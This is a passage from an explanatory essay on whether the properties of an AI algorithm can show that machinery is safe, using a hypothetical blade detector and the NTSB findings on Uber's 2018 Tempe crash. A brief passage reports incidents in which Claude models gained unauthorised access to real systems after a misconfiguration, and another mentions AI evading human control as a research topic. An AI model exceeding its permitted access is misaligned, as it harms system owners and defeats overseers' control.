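The United Kingdom initially took a different approach. In a 2023 white paper, its government characterised AI by its adaptivity and autonomy, much as the AI Act does. But it proposed five broad principles, including safety, security and robustness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, and did not at first plan to make them legally binding. This approach avoids having a product's risk class change when someone publishes a standard, but it gives manufacturers less notice of what regulators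 will expect. Northern Ireland is an exception for machinery, because the Windsor Framework, under which some EU law applies there, lists the Machinery Regulation (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026).

### Is the list of requirements complete?

A detector could meet every requirement in both laws and still be unsafe if the lists leave something out. Wolny and colleagues object that neither law explains why its requirements should be considered complete. Neither contains a structured argument, as a safety case would, that a product meeting the requirements is safe. They add that the Commission's requests to the standards bodies do not state how detailed the standards must be, so gaps in the laws could remain in the standards.

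Mattiuzzo and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2021, when both laws were still proposals. They observed that this kind of regulation defines safety mainly through processes that an assessor can check, rather than through properties of the product. Cautious lawmakers would have shown that the criteria were complete and reliable before writing them into law. According to Mattiuzzo and colleagues, the lawmakers believed they did not have time for this.

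The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem because it does not rely only on a list. Manufacturers must identify each machine's hazards and reduce the risks, and control systems must prevent hazardous situations. If the detector misses kneeling fitters, the manufacturer cannot defend it on the grounds that no article mentions kneeling. This general duty covers every hazard, but it relies on the manufacturer to find them and does not state how much evidence is enough.

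Keeping laws this general makes sense because technology changes before they are replaced. The 2006 directive will have been in force for about two decades when the Machinery Regulation replaces it, and nobody in 2006 could have written sensible tests for today's neural networks. Standards bodies can revise a test without a vote in parliament, and they can set different limits for different products. A maximum of one miss in ten million entries suits the blade but would be needlessly strict for a sensor that opens a shop door.

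General wording can also be too strict if taken literally. The Machinery Regulation states that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". Any detector that ever missed a person would seem to break this rule. However, under the Regulation, a manufacturer that cannot fully meet an objective, given the state of the art, must come as close as possible. For the blade, someone still has to decide whether one miss in ten million entries is close enough. Without a suitable standard, the manufacturer has to propose the limit and, where a notified body takes part, persuade that body to accept it.

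## Can properties of an algorithm show that a product is safe?

To persuade a notified body that one miss in ten million entries is close enough, the manufacturer needs an argument that leads from the detector to the safety of the machine. If it relies only on the six properties, it would look like this:

1. Coverage: the properties cover every way in which the AI component can contribute to harm.
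2. Measurement: assessors can measure each property for the intended use.
3. Carry-over: good values for the component carry over to the product.
4. Persistence: the values stay good for as long as people use the product.
5. So the product is acceptably safe.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the blade could also injure someone when a bolt in its mounting comes loose. The premises show at most that the AI component doesn't make the machine unacceptably dangerous. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives a fuller version of the claim that needs support: within its defined scope, the whole system achieves its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its lifecycle.

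### A detector that passes and detects nobody

The coverage premise fails because accuracy is not one of the six properties. A one-line program that always answers "no person" can do well on all six and still miss everyone. It is perfectly robust, and people can write its requirements as fully as they could for the neural network. Anyone can predict its output, an assessor can read it, nobody updates it, and the machine has an emergency stop. Robustness excludes this program only if its definition requires acceptable behaviour, which makes accuracy part of robustness.

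Adding accuracy would not complete the list of properties. Steimers and Schneider had to add hardware to their own list after studying fatal accidents, and further accidents could show that something else is missing.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and one operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

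The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. The system then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It was designed to then delay braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and leave the operator to take over. It did not alert her until that second was over. By then the system could not prevent the collision. Its designers had ruled out hard braking merely to soften an impact, so it planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.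 The car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. The system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

| What the NTSB reported | Property |
|---|---|
| The design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Specifiability |
| The system kept changing its classification of the same person | Robustness |
| The software discarded her track at each change | None, since this was a rule for combining the system's parts |
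| The company did not adequately manage limitations it should have anticipated | Predictability, in part |
| The operator got no alert when the system held back the brakes | Transparency |
| Uber's system had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, and the operator was distracted | Controllability |
| Uber rarely checked videos of its operators and had an inadequate safety culture | None |
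| Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient | None |

The list covers the technical findings fairly well, although sorting them is easier after the crash than before it. It covers the organisational failings poorly, because an assessor could rate all six properties of the driving system without discovering them. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and traced Uber's contribution to its inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division for its test programme and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks.

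### What assessors can measure

Uber's test cars had driven the route where the crash happened about 50,000 times. Even if none of those trips had ended in a death, they would support only the claim that at most about one trip in 17,000 ends in a fatal crash. Many of the trips were probably driven with earlier software, which weakens that claim.

More testing would not solve every measurement problem. Assessors can count only the written requirements, not those that nobody thought of. Uber could have found that its system recognised pedestrians at crosswalks very well without discovering that it also needed a requirement to recognise them elsewhere. Controllability cannot be measured for the algorithm alone, because it depends on the brakes, the people and the time available.

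### Reliable parts in an unsafe whole

Safety engineers object most strongly to the premise that an algorithm's properties carry over to the product. In her introduction to the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method, Nancy Leveson explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when no component has failed. Roel Dobbe applies Leveson's lessons to AI in an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, arguing that a well-performing model is not sufficient for safety.

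The air jet that cleans the blade's lens could cause an accident of this kind. Suppose it fires for half a second every ten minutes and blurs the image, so the controller ignores the detector during each blast to avoid a false stop. The jet, the detector and the controller all work as intended. But someone who enters just as a blast begins can get 0.8 metres closer to the blade than planned, which uses up the whole allowance for outstretched arms and measurement error. With ten entries an hour, someone would enter during a blast about once every 120 hours. Testing the detector's miss rate on clean or dusty images would not reveal this problem.

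The Uber car in Tempe had two braking systems, Uber's own and one from the car's manufacturer, Volvo. They could not safely run together because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two commands, so Uber's system switched Volvo's off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two systems so that both could stay on.

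Two limits in Uber's braking software, which were separate from the part that classified the woman, also mattered. One capped braking at 7 metres per second squared, and the other capped how quickly braking could build up. The car covered about 22 metres after the system recognised the emergency. Immediately braking at the maximum over that distance would have reduced the impact speed to about 28 km/h. With the limit on build-up, the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h.

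Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with few exceptions, asking whether an AI model is safe only makes sense in a specified context. For example, an email that asks someone to click a link can be ordinary or fraudulent depending on the linked page, which the model that wrote the email never receives. They are writing mainly about misuse, and they consider the argument weaker for accidents.

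Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that safety measures sometimes make sense at the level of the model. The two positions are compatible, because retraining the detector on kneeling fitters may be the best way to prevent injuries even though nobody can tell from the model alone how many it will prevent. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, while people who work on the safety of large general-purpose models usually study features that are not specific to one application, such as the ability to evade human control.

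The context includes the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

Component values can still apply to the product if engineers derive them from an analysis of it. For example, the blade's 2.1-metre zone gives the machine time to stop for anyone the detector spots, so the detector's miss rate per entry translates directly into a rate of dangerous failures. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes using safety cases to identify assumptions about the context, and building them from modules so that a manufacturer can use its suppliers' cases.

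Those assumptions can easily be false. The supplier might test the detector with a camera three metres above the floor, and the manufacturer might mount the camera at five metres. A person lying on the floor would then cover only about a third as many pixels, so the supplier's miss rate would no longer apply.

### The same algorithm in a changed product

A machine can become less safe even if its detector's parameters are frozen. If wear lengthens the blade's stopping time from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, a person can get 0.32 metres closer before it stops. Uber removed a safeguard without changing the algorithm when it began testing with one operator in each car instead of two, about five months before the Tempe crash.

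The persistence premise therefore has to cover the brakes, the staff and the workshop as well as the model. Lee and colleagues point out that a model from a supplier may change even if the manufacturer never modifies it.

### Starting from behaviour

Nolte and colleagues recommend starting at the other end. Because they attribute many of the difficulties in assuring automated vehicles to open environments, they want engineers to decide how the vehicle must behave before they consider which technology will control it. In their hypothetical example, a car approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The analysis goes roughly like this:

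1. Identify the hazardous behaviour, which is staying in the lane at a speed that leaves too little time to brake.
2. Set a safety goal, which is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.
3. Look for what the specification lacks. Here it does not mention hidden areas that could contain people.
4. State what the car must be able to do, which is to respond to people it cannot yet detect.
5. Derive requirements for the AI, such as training data with labelled hidden areas.

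An assessor who began with robustness might have tested the same model in fog and rain without thinking of parked vehicles. Starting from behaviour also makes it easier to find remedies outside the model, such as driving more slowly past parked vehicles.

For the blade, the hazardous behaviour is turning, or starting to turn again, while someone is within reach. Suppose a fitter has been lying behind a pallet for ten minutes, and the controller restarts the blade because the detector reports an empty zone. The detector's miss rate measures how often it misses people entering the zone, so the detector could meet the limit of one miss in ten million entries and still fail here. The manufacturer could require someone to walk round the machine before each restart, or keep the blade locked while a pallet hides part of the zone.

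This approach still needs the properties, because someone has to measure whether the model meets the requirements derived from the analysis. Nolte and colleagues call their method a starting point and stress that researchers still need better ways to connect a model's performance with the safety of the whole vehicle.

Engineers also have to act on the scenarios they identify. Uber's software did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, even though the company trained its operators to watch for them. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

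### When one property improves at another's expense

The six properties depend on one another, so an assessor can't rate them separately and add up the results. Testing robustness requires specifying which behaviour is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues note that poor robustness and a lack of explanations are both connected to the models' complexity.

Improving one property can also make another worse. Suppose the detector has recorded 15 million entries without a miss, which supports a limit of one miss in five million. The manufacturer then retrains it, and tests with heavy dust suggest that the new version is more robust. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that further training makes a model's earlier proofs and validation obsolete.

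A hundred machines running around the clock would need about 20 months to record another 15 million entries. Until then, the manufacturer has to choose between a version that is probably better and one backed by much stronger evidence. It could run the new version alongside the old one without letting the new one control the blade, but meanwhile only the old version would protect people in dusty workshops.

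Fewer failures can reduce controllability. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it rarely fails. Uber's one-second delay made unnecessary hard braking less likely, but took away most of the time left to brake. Publishing a network's parameters makes the network more transparent, but helps an attacker calculate which changes to an image will fool it. Training the network to resist such attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

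### A checklist of ways to fail

The properties of an algorithm do not prove that a product is safe. They are best defended as serving a more modest purpose. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) accepts that safety is largely meaningful only for a system, but adds that engineers can state properties of components that are relevant to the system's safety. On this view, each of the six properties corresponds to a way in which a safety argument can fail.

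| Property | What a bad result puts in doubt |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Whether the tests checked the right behaviour |
| Predictability | Whether misses concentrate in scenes that nobody has protected |
| Robustness | Whether the test results apply in a real workshop |
| Transparency | Whether an assessor can check the evidence |
| Controllability | Whether anything else prevents harm after a miss |
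| Changeability | Whether the evidence concerns the version in use |

A product can be safe even if its algorithm does badly on these properties. Mattiuzzo and colleagues accepted a driverless transport vehicle with learned navigation because protective sensors and conventional speed control prevented collisions. Likewise, an opaque detector would not matter much if a fixed guard kept everyone away from the blade. Good results for the algorithm remove only one reason to doubt that the product is safe. The manufacturer still needs a safety case that starts from the hazards of the whole machine, although nobody has strong evidence that safety cases make products safer.

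Used this way, the list would have helped in Tempe. Someone who asked what would prevent harm if the system misjudged a pedestrian would have found that the emergency brake was disabled and that the system relied on a single operator. They would not have needed to foresee a woman pushing a bicycle or know how the software handled changes in an object's classification.

The checklist would have helped less with how Uber supervised its operators. The company already had cameras facing them, and in the eleven months to February 2018 it identified 18 operators who broke its rule against using phones. But it checked the recordings infrequently, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that it had reviewed any recordings of this operator before the crash.
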